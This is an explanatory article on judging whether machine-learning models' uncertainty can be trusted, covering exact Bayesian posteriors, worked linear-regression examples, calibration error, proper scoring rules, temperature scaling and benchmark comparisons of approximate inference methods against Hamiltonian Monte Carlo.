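# How to check whether a machine-learning model's uncertainty can be trusted: predictive distributions, exact posteriors and benchmark scores

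## What would it mean for a model's uncertainty to be right?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Many models return probabilities instead of a single answer. A classifier may give a 70 per cent chance that a scan shows a tumour, and a forecasting model may give tomorrow's temperature as a bell curve centred on 14 degrees. The probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outputs for a given input make up its predictive distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model with 95 per cent confidence in the wrong class gives false assurance, while one that reports high uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in.

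A probability is harder to check than a single answer, which can be compared with what happened. If a model gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of having a tumour, finding the tumour doesn't show that 70 per cent was right or that 40 per cent would have been wrong. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) noted in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the "ground truth" for uncertainty is usually missing. Researchers therefore have to choose what to grade a model's probabilities against. They use the outcomes themselves, the answer that follows exactly from the model's own assumptions, or the process that generated the data, if it is known.

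### Averaging over what the data leave open

Training data rarely single out one setting of the weights. Standard training keeps one setting that fits well and discards the others. A Bayesian treatment keeps all of them and attaches a probability to each. It starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data D under a given setting of the weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

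p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the output y for a new input x, one then averages the predictions of all the settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) give the intuition behind it in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*. If we draw several settings of the weights, the more their predictions disagree, the higher the uncertainty.

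Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a neural network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) describe it in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* as an integral over millions of dimensions, across a posterior with many separate peaks. Some simpler models have an exact solution, and one is small enough to follow in full.

### One case with an exact answer

Suppose that y = wx + noise, where the slope w is the only weight. The prior for w is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25. The only training observation is y = 1 at x = 1.

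Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give the general formulas in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, and here they reduce to arithmetic. The posterior precision, which is the inverse of the posterior variance, is the sum of the precisions contributed by the prior and the observation. The prior contributes 1 and the observation contributes x²/0.25 = 4, so the posterior precision is 5 and the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2. The posterior mean is 4/5 = 0.8. The observation alone would give a slope of 1, and the prior moves the estimate toward 0.

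For a new input x, the predictive mean is 0.8x. The predictive variance is 0.25 from the noise plus 0.2x² from uncertainty about the slope.

| Input x | Predictive mean | Variance from noise | Variance from the slope | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 2.05 |

In the row for x = 0, the only uncertainty left is noise, although the data include no observation at that point. The model is certain of the line's value there only because it assumes no intercept, so every line it allows passes through the origin.

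The same belief can be described in two ways. In weight space, the space of parameter values, it is a bell curve over the slope w. In function space, the space of input-output functions, it is a fan of straight lines through the origin. We can also derive the fan without using w, because the prior implies that the function's values at inputs x and x′ have covariance xx′. Conditioning on the single noisy observation then gives a mean of x/1.25 = 0.8x and a variance of x² − x²/1.25 = 0.2x², as before. Rasmussen and Williams treat the two views as equivalent ways of getting the same predictions.

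Weight space and function space are less interchangeable as ways of looking at a neural network. Wilson (2026), in the lecture slides *Gaussian Processes*, argues that a model's statistical properties can't be determined from its parameters alone, because they depend on how the parameters combine with the form of the function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but none of its predictions, so the two networks are identical in function space.

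### Noise and lack of knowledge

The two variance columns in the table correspond to a distinction made throughout the field between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More training data could remove only the epistemic part. With 100 observations at x = 1 instead of one, the posterior variance of the slope would fall from 0.2 to 1/401, about 0.0025. The predictive variance at x = 3 would fall from 2.05 to about 0.27, just above the noise variance of 0.25.

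When the output is a class rather than a number, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

Take an ensemble of two models that answer a yes-or-no question, and average their probabilities. In one case the members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In another, both give 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.5 either way, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the predictive distribution cannot tell the cases apart. The members can. A prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.33 nats, and the difference,

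entropy of the average − average entropy of the members = 0.69 − 0.33 ≈ 0.37 nats,

is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. When both members give 0.5, the difference is zero. The usual reading is that the average entropy of the members is aleatoric and the mutual information is epistemic: the first pair disagree about something that data could settle, while the second pair agree that the question is a coin toss.

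Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that mutual information equals the amount one expects to learn about which model is right by observing the outcome. If "yes" occurs in the first case, belief in the two members shifts from 50:50 to 90:10. In the second case, no outcome could shift it.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model as well as on the world. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion, while radioactive decay stays random however rich the model. They add that the members' average entropy measures noise cleanly only if each member is well calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric for one choice of model and input features and as epistemic for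 another.

### How far apart two predictions are

Comparing a model's predictive distribution with a better one requires a measure of distance. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

This is the expected log ratio of p's probability to q's when outcomes follow p. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that p allows. It also depends on which distribution is p. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.37 nats with the 0.9 as p and 0.51 nats with the 0.5 as p. The 0.37 matches the mutual information above because mutual information is also the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's.

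Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|. If there are two outcomes, and p gives one of them probability 0.9 while q gives it 0.5, the total variation is 0.4. It lies between 0 and 1, stays the same if p and q are swapped, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. For continuous outputs, integrals replace the sums in both formulas.

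In the linear example, the same mistake about the slope can be harmless or severe depending on the input. Suppose a fast approximation gives the slope its correct mean, 0.8, but no uncertainty. Its predictive variance is then 0.25 everywhere. At x = 0.5, the exact variance is 0.30, and the KL divergence from the exact prediction to the approximate one is a negligible 0.009 nats. At x = 3, the exact variance is 2.05, and the divergence is about 2.5 nats.

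### Ways to approximate the posterior

Since the exact average is out of reach for networks, researchers have developed substitutes, which differ mainly in what they give up.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) involves the least approximation. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior, and an accept-or-reject rule at the end of each slide ensures that the recorded positions converge to true posterior samples, given enough computation. Izmailov and colleagues report that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors. Stochastic-gradient MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC) needs far less computation because it computes each step from a small random subset of the data. It is also biased, because the subsets add noise and it normally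 skips the accept-or-reject rule.

Other methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior. Mean-field variational inference looks for the distribution q with the smallest KL(q ‖ posterior) among those in which all weights are independent. The Laplace approximation finds a peak of the posterior and centers a Gaussian there, with a width that matches the curvature.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables some of a network's units. Dropout sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, keeps the random disabling on at prediction time, runs the network repeatedly, and averages the results. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derives this procedure as a form of variational inference. A deep ensemble is simpler. The user trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks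 and presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian ones, though later work has reinterpreted it as a rough posterior average, with each network at a different peak of the posterior.

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on functions: the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The fan of lines above is one example. With Gaussian noise and a fixed covariance rule, the posterior predictive can be computed exactly, which makes a Gaussian process a convenient reference for checking other methods.

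### Three standards

Nearly every published comparison judges a model's uncertainty against observed outcomes. A tester holds back part of the data and computes, for example, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right) or the test log-likelihood (the average log probability that the model gave to what happened). These scores require no theory of where the data came from, but a wrong model can still do well on them. Haußmann and colleagues stress that prediction intervals can contain the truth at the stated rate even when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the model matches the process behind the data.

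An approximation can also be judged by its fidelity, meaning how close its posterior predictive is to the exact one under the stated model, whatever either scores on test data. *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions* (2026) includes a typical check of this kind, the KL divergence from an analytic posterior predictive on a linear problem with Gaussian noise. This standard is stricter than strong benchmark performance, which, as Izmailov and colleagues point out, does not imply fidelity. In 2021 they knew of no popular approximation that anyone had compared directly with the true posterior on practical networks and datasets. The standard is laxer in that it doesn't test the model's assumptions. If the real relationship in the linear example has an intercept, the exact posterior still gives no uncertainty about the line's value at the origin, and a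 perfect approximation reproduces that error.

A tester who writes the program that generates the data knows the true probabilities. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) is a benchmark built this way, with data generated by a neural-network-based process. Physicists use the same principle in "closure tests". As Haußmann and colleagues describe them, the tester generates many synthetic datasets from a reference model, repeats the entire learning procedure on each, and compares the results with the truth. This is not possible in a real experiment with a single dataset. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a smaller study by Antorán, Liu and colleagues, drew toy data from a Gaussian process and fitted small networks by several approximate methods. The uncertainties looked plausible when the noise was constant, but the methods underestimated epistemic uncertainty when the noise varied with the input.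 Because the data came from a Gaussian process rather than from the networks being fitted, such an underestimate can come from the approximation, the model, or both.

The standards can disagree even in the one-weight example. Suppose the true slope is 0.8. The approximate method, which ignores all doubt about the slope, then matches the generating process perfectly at every input, and future outcomes will confirm its predictions. It is still 2.5 nats away from the exact posterior predictive at x = 3, because one noisy observation could not justify that confidence. Now suppose the true slope is 0.4, which is quite plausible under the posterior. The true mean at x = 3 is then 1.2, and the approximate method's prediction of 2.4 is off by 2.4 of its own standard deviations, while the exact prediction is off by less than one of its own. Comparison with the exact posterior shows that the approximate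 method's success in the first case was luck.

Haußmann and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, with a square cut out of the middle of the training data and HMC as the reference. On held-out points, HMC and mean-field variational inference had the same calibration error, 0.032, and nearly the same score on a second measure. The scores were this close even though mean-field inference attributed its uncertainty in the missing square to noise, while HMC distinguished uncertainty due to the crescents' overlap from uncertainty due to the lack of data.

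Exact posteriors and known processes are mostly available for small problems, where they serve as sanity checks. *Bayesian inference to study a signal with two or more decaying particles* (2022), a particle-physics paper, recommends running such checks routinely, with a toy model whose distributions are all known. A failure on such a simple problem is informative because it has few possible explanations. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks with 50 hidden units on a regression problem with two clusters of points and a gap between them. HMC and the matching Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable answers, with much more uncertainty in the gap than near the data. Mean-field variational inference and dropout sampling missed this increase. Since the near-exact methods showed it under the same model and prior, the approximations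 were at fault.

Success proves much less. In the one-weight example the posterior is a single Gaussian, so the Laplace approximation recovers it exactly. Mean-field variational inference with a Gaussian does too, because with only one weight there are no dependencies between weights to miss. Both methods would pass perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how they behave on a network with millions of interdependent weights.

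## What do accuracy, calibration and log-likelihood on a benchmark measure?

Benchmarks score networks of realistic size on held-out examples from public datasets. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) compared two image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The classifier built on the VGG16 network was more accurate but markedly overconfident, while GoogLeNet was better calibrated. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compared the accuracy, calibration and likelihood of deep ensembles tuned in different ways on four tasks (images, graphs, tables and text). Both papers use several measures because a model can score well on one measure and badly on another.

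### The usual scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct class. A correct answer counts the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

Calibration concerns that probability. A model's confidence on an input is the highest probability it gives to any class, and the model is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. Few held-out examples share exactly the same confidence, so testers group similar ones into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width and made this formula, the expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure:

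ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of held-out examples, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that the model got right, and conf(Bₘ) is the model's average confidence on them.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over the classes and averaged over the examples:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c (qᵢ(c) − 1[yᵢ = c])²

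where qᵢ(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c for example i, and 1[yᵢ = c] is one for the right class and zero for the others. Lower is better. Some authors also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Test log-likelihood averages the log probabilities of the observed outcomes:

test log-likelihood = (1/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ)

The negative log-likelihood, also called the log loss, is better when lower. For continuous outcomes, the log-likelihood uses a probability density instead of a probability.

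### Perfect calibration with and without information

Suppose that 70 per cent of examples belong to class A and 30 per cent to class B. A "constant" model gives A a probability of 0.70 on every input. An "informed" model has found a feature that divides the inputs into two equal halves. It gives A a probability of 0.95 in one half and 0.45 in the other, and these are the true frequencies. A "shifted" model uses the same feature, but its probabilities are 0.05 too low, at 0.90 and 0.40. With unlimited test data, the scores are:

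| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.70) | 70% | 0 | 0.420 | 0.611 |
| Informed (0.95 or 0.45) | 75% | 0 | 0.295 | 0.443 |
| Shifted (0.90 or 0.40) | 75% | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.454 |

The constant model's log loss is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611. For the informed model, the same calculation gives 0.199 in one half and 0.688 in the other, for an average of 0.443. Both models are perfectly calibrated, even though the constant model makes the same prediction for every input. The constant model lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the predicted probabilities. More generally, Haußmann and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated with predictions too diffuse to be useful.

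Ranking models by calibration error can be misleading. The constant model has a lower calibration error than the shifted model, but the shifted model's predictions are much more useful, and its Brier score and log loss are far better.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution based on the outcome that occurs. Let p be the true distribution of outcomes for an input and q the prediction. The rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a worse one. A forecaster can therefore get the best expected score under a strictly proper rule only by reporting the true probabilities.

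Log-likelihood has this property. Its expected value when outcomes follow p is

E[ln q(y)] = E[ln p(y)] − E[ln (p(y)/q(y))] = E[ln p(y)] − KL(p ‖ q)

The term E[ln p(y)] does not depend on the model, so expected log-likelihood equals minus the KL divergence from the data distribution p to the prediction q, up to a constant. The divergence is zero only when q = p. In the example, the divergence for the constant model is 0.201 nats in one half of the inputs and 0.135 nats in the other. The average, 0.168, is the difference between the two log losses, 0.611 and 0.443.

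The Brier score is also strictly proper, by similar algebra. Its expected value is Σ p(c)(1 − p(c)) + Σ (q(c) − p(c))², and only the second sum depends on the prediction. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because any prediction with the right top class gets the same score. Calibration error isn't either, because the constant model has zero calibration error even though its probabilities are wrong for every input.

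In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) exploited this gap on a real benchmark. They used a vision transformer, a widely used image classifier, and 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They measured the model's accuracy on 10,000 of the images, then used that accuracy as its confidence in every prediction on the other 40,000. They left the predicted classes unchanged and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

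| Version of the classifier | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The trick beats temperature scaling, a standard correction explained below, if we judge by accuracy and calibration error alone. But the altered model no longer separates easy images from hard ones, and its log loss has more than doubled. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers report or emphasise only accuracy and calibration error. They don't dispute these findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend always reporting a proper score as well.

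### The case for test log-likelihood

The identity above is the strongest argument for benchmark scores. Nobody knows the data distribution p, but held-out examples are draws from it, and averaging ln q(y) over enough of them estimates the expected log-likelihood. So a tester can find out which of two models is closer to p in KL divergence without knowing p. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, point out that this requires only that the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The model may be misspecified, and it needs no prior or posterior.

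Unlike comparison with an exact posterior, held-out data can reveal that a model's assumptions are wrong. If the real line in the previous section's one-weight example had an intercept of 1, the model's mistaken assumption would lower its log-likelihood on held-out observations at x = 0 by an average of 2 nats each.

On real data, the constant in the identity, E[ln p(y)], is unknown, so a log loss of 0.443 could be the best achievable or could leave much room for improvement. The tester can rank models but can't determine how far the best one is from the true distribution. As the previous section noted, a higher score also doesn't establish fidelity.

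Scores on a finite test set are noisy. Deshpande and colleagues put an interval of two standard errors around each model's score and call a difference real only if the intervals do not overlap. This rule would typically separate the informed model from the constant one with 1,000 test examples, but not with 100. Separating the informed model from the shifted one, a gap of only 0.011 nats, would take about 31,000 examples. Averaging the differences between the two models example by example would reduce that to about 620, because both models are scored on the same easy and hard cases.

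Log loss is also very sensitive to rare, confident mistakes. Chidambaram and Ge tried two other corrections, histogram binning and isotonic regression, that can give some classes a probability of exactly zero. Both produced an infinite log loss, though their accuracies were 82 and 84 per cent. Their Brier scores, which can't exceed 2, were 0.27 and 0.24. An infinite penalty suits a system that must never rule out something possible, but a single mislabelled test image can also cause it.

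### Bins and sample size

Another problem with calibration error is that its value depends on how the tester computes it. Suppose a model has confidence 0.92 on half of its inputs and is right on 98 per cent of them, and has confidence 0.98 on the other half and is right on 92 per cent. If the tester groups predictions by confidence into ten equal-width bins, they all fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.95, so the calibration error is zero. With twenty bins, the two halves fall into separate bins and the error is 0.06.

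Narrower bins hold fewer examples, so their accuracies are noisier, and the absolute value in the formula turns that noise into apparent error. If a perfectly calibrated model has confidence 0.8 on all 25 examples in a bin, chance alone will make the observed accuracy differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average. With 2,500 examples, the average difference is about 0.006. Differences in calibration error between test sets of different sizes may therefore mostly reflect this bias.

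Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, add that the bias can differ between models on the same test set, so even the ranking of the models is doubtful. They tried a refined measure that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and covers all classes instead of only the top one. Its ranking of methods still changed with the number of bins and with the cutoff below which it drops small probabilities.

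Regression, where the output is a number, has no settled measure either. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) collects many calibration metrics for regression models and concludes that relying on a single one can bias a comparison. It suggests synthetic data as the most promising way to test the metrics.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T first:

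q = softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The tester picks the T that gives the highest log-likelihood on a separate validation set. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so a single network's accuracy stays the same.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for calibration after finding that modern networks were usually overconfident, with calibration errors typically between 4 and 10 per cent. They also saw that overconfidence can develop once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, because it can then lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while test log loss got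 worse. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of one 110-layer network on the same dataset from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

If fitting one number in under a second can remove most of a model's calibration error, a comparison of unscaled models may mostly reflect which models happened to have a good temperature. Ashukha and colleagues showed in 2020 that this affects rankings. On ImageNet, they gave each member of a deep ensemble a randomly cropped or flipped version of the image. This seemed to worsen the ensemble's log-likelihood, but after temperature scaling it improved it. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, scaling removed most of the advantage that dropout sampling, variational inference and the Laplace approximation had over a single ordinary network, for all but one architecture.

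They therefore proposed comparing methods only at their best temperatures. To avoid needing extra data, they split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on each half, scored the other half with it, and averaged over five such splits. They then asked how many independently trained networks would match each method's score. For one network design on CIFAR-10, averaging 100 dropout samples matched about 1.1 networks. But log-likelihood at the best temperature had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a method that scores higher on it may just be better at picking the right class.

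Later work has complicated the advice. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite a 2021 result by Wu and Gales that an ensemble of individually calibrated networks can be underconfident. For example, suppose two classes are equally common and two networks each pick the right one 80 per cent of the time, with confidence 0.8 and independent errors. When they agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time, but their averaged confidence is still 0.8. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found clear benefits from fitting one temperature to the ensemble's averaged prediction, though the gain varied by task and metric.

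The best recalibration method also depends on how calibration error is defined. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found temperature scaling better for an error based on KL divergence and isotonic regression better for one based on squared differences. Recalibration can also greatly reduce calibration error while changing a proper score only slightly. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling cut one method's calibration error by 59 per cent but its Brier score by only 4.6 per cent.

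Whether to scale before comparing depends on what the tester wants to know. The scaled score is relevant for choosing a system to deploy, since anyone can apply the correction. It can mislead a tester who is checking how closely predictions match the stated model's posterior predictive, because a rescaled prediction is generally no longer that distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studied both scaled and unscaled predictions.

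### Calibration when the parameters are uncertain

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, raises a more basic objection to calibration error. The usual test assumes that a good model's 50 per cent intervals contain half of the observed outcomes. Gopal argues that they need not if the model is uncertain about its parameters, because all the outcomes depend on the same unknown parameters.

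In Gopal's example, the model's belief about a parameter θ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each outcome is θ plus noise of variance 1. The predictive distribution for each outcome is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose the true θ is 0.5, which is quite likely under this belief. The model assigns a probability of one half to an outcome below 0, but only 31 per cent of outcomes fall there. More test data will not close this gap, so the calibration error stays above zero even though the model's belief was reasonable.

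A wrong model can also have zero calibration error. The error would be zero if the outcomes were independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, but the model would be wrong because every value of θ implies outcomes with variance 1.

Gopal's alternative is a posterior predictive check. The tester draws one set of parameters from the posterior, uses it to simulate outcomes for the whole test set, and computes the calibration error of the model's predictions on the simulated data. Repeating this many times gives the range of calibration errors to expect if the model is right, and the tester checks whether the error on the real data falls within that range.

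The argument shows that a non-zero calibration error does not prove bad inference. How much this matters in practice depends on how much epistemic uncertainty remains. In the example, the model is never trained on the outcomes it is tested on. Training on 100 of them would remove nearly all of its uncertainty about θ and most of its calibration error. The problem is therefore most serious when training data is scarce or inputs are unfamiliar. A user who needs the stated frequencies to hold on one particular dataset also has reason to care about the error, whatever its cause. On its own, the proposed check is easy for a very uncertain model to pass, because such a model predicts a wide range of results. Gopal recommends reporting the width of that range as well.

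### Why one label per input is not enough

Most benchmarks have a single label for each input, so none of the scores above can separate noise from ignorance. For example, a model might give 0.5 for every image in a yes-or-no task. In one version of the task, a fair coin decides the label each time someone labels an image. In another, every image has a fixed label that a better model could learn, and half of the labels are "yes". In both versions, the model has an accuracy of 50 per cent, a calibration error of zero and a log loss of 0.693. But all of its uncertainty is aleatoric in the coin version, whereas learning could remove all of it in the other.

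A second, independent label for each image would distinguish the two versions, because the two labels agree half the time in the coin version and always agree in the fixed version. Adding more images with one label each would not help.

The scores in this section also can't show whether disagreement among an ensemble's members is informative, because they use only the averaged prediction. In the previous section's example, one ensemble was split between 0.9 and 0.1 and the other agreed on 0.5. Both average 0.5, so they get identical scores on any set of labels. Temperature scaling of the average doesn't separate them, since 0.5 stays 0.5 at every temperature. Researchers need other tests of the disagreement, such as whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs or identifies the examples most worth labelling.

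## Can a worse approximation of the posterior get a better test score?

Yes, because an error in computing the posterior can happen to move the predictions closer to the data distribution, which raises the test log-likelihood. The exact posterior predictive is usually some distance from the data distribution, because the model's assumptions are wrong or there is little training data.

Suppose that a model treats each outcome as an unknown mean θ plus noise of variance 1. Its prior for θ is nearly flat and it has ten training observations, so the exact posterior for θ has a variance of 1/10, and the posterior predictive has a variance of 1.1. But the real noise has a variance of 1.7. To keep things simple, let θ be 1 and let the ten observations average exactly 1, so that the predictions have the right centre. The expected log-likelihood of a Gaussian prediction with the right mean and variance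 v is then

−½ ln(2πv) − 1.7/(2v)

which is −1.739 for the exact posterior predictive. Now suppose that a faulty algorithm finds the right centre but gives θ a variance of 0.7 instead of 0.1. Its predictive variance is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, the same as that of the data, and no prediction can have a better expected score.

| Posterior | Variance of θ | 95% interval for θ | Predictive variance | Expected log-likelihood |
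|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 1.1 | −1.739 |
| Faulty | 0.7 | −0.64 to 2.64 | 1.7 | −1.684 |

The exact posterior shows clearly that the mean is positive, while the faulty one leaves its sign unclear. The exact posterior is slightly overconfident, but even with the real noise variance, the posterior variance would be only 0.17. The faulty algorithm's extra variance compensates for noise missing from the model. This misrepresents aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic, but the score for single outcomes depends only on the total of the two.

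If the real noise had a variance below 1, an algorithm that underestimated the uncertainty about θ would also score better than the exact posterior.

### Model error and inference error

Let p be the data distribution, q* the exact posterior predictive and q the approximate one. The amount by which the approximation's expected log-likelihood falls short of the best possible is

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ q*) + E_p[ln (q*(y)/q(y))]

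The first term on the right comes from the model, the prior and the limited data, and it would remain even if the inference were perfect. The second term is the effect of the inference error on the score. It can be negative because it is an average over outcomes from p. In the example, it is −0.055 nats.

To measure fidelity, we average the same log ratio over outcomes from q* instead of p. This average, KL(q* ‖ q), is never negative and is 0.041 nats in the example. If q* equals p, the two averages always agree, so ranking methods by expected test log-likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by fidelity. Otherwise, both the averages and the rankings can differ.

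A benchmark score reflects only the sum of the two terms. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, objected that the usual metrics conflate bad models with bad inference. They proposed using test scores to compare inference methods only on synthetic datasets built so that the exact posterior predictive is well calibrated. To see how much this matters, they ran the same methods on data that suited the model and on data that didn't.

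### Ten methods against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

For regression, Yao and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and supplied the true noise level. They ran HMC for 50,000 iterations as the reference. For each of the ten methods that use less compute, they tried 20 random starts and kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

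The outcomes in the first task follow y = 0.1x³ plus noise of variance 0.25. The 80 training inputs lie between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, leaving a gap in the middle, while the 200 test inputs cover the whole range. The prior allows functions that vary much more than this curve, which is almost flat across the gap. HMC's uncertainty therefore widens in the gap, more than is needed to cover the test outcomes there.

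Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast method that keeps a separate Gaussian for each weight, gives nearly the same mean prediction as HMC but far too little uncertainty in the gap. It still gets a better test log-likelihood, −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC.

In the second task, the data vary about as much as expected under the prior. The curve is −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), with noise of variance 0.04, and only two of the 82 training inputs lie in the middle third of the range. The widths in the table are averages for the 95 per cent prediction intervals, and coverage is the share of test outcomes inside them.

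| Method | Log-likelihood, task 1 | Width, task 1 | Log-likelihood, task 2 | Coverage, task 2 | Width, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Black-box alpha-divergence | −0.48 | 3.21 | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |
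| Dropout sampling | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | −0.34 | 2.31 | −12.55 | 65% | 1.21 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | −0.30 | 2.04 | −13.85 | 63% | 0.92 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | −0.34 | 2.45 | −26.69 | 64% | 1.47 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

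Seven of the ten methods outscored HMC on the first task, and all seven had narrower intervals. The other three had wider intervals and scored worse than HMC. Stochastic-gradient HMC came last, although Yao and colleagues judged its predictions the most similar to HMC's.

Probabilistic backpropagation had the best score on the first task and the worst on the second. Its intervals were barely wider than the noise alone requires on both tasks (2.01 against 1.96 on the first, 0.81 against 0.78 on the second). Ignoring uncertainty about the curve did no harm on the first task because the method interpolated well there, but it severely hurt the score on the second, where the method interpolated poorly.

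Coverage did not distinguish the methods on the first task, because every method's intervals contained all the test outcomes. Those outcomes seem to have had no noise, since probabilistic backpropagation had a root-mean-square error of 0.12 while the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Probabilistic backpropagation's predictive distribution was close to the true curve plus the true noise, so noise in the test outcomes would have lowered all the scores but probably not the method's advantage over HMC.

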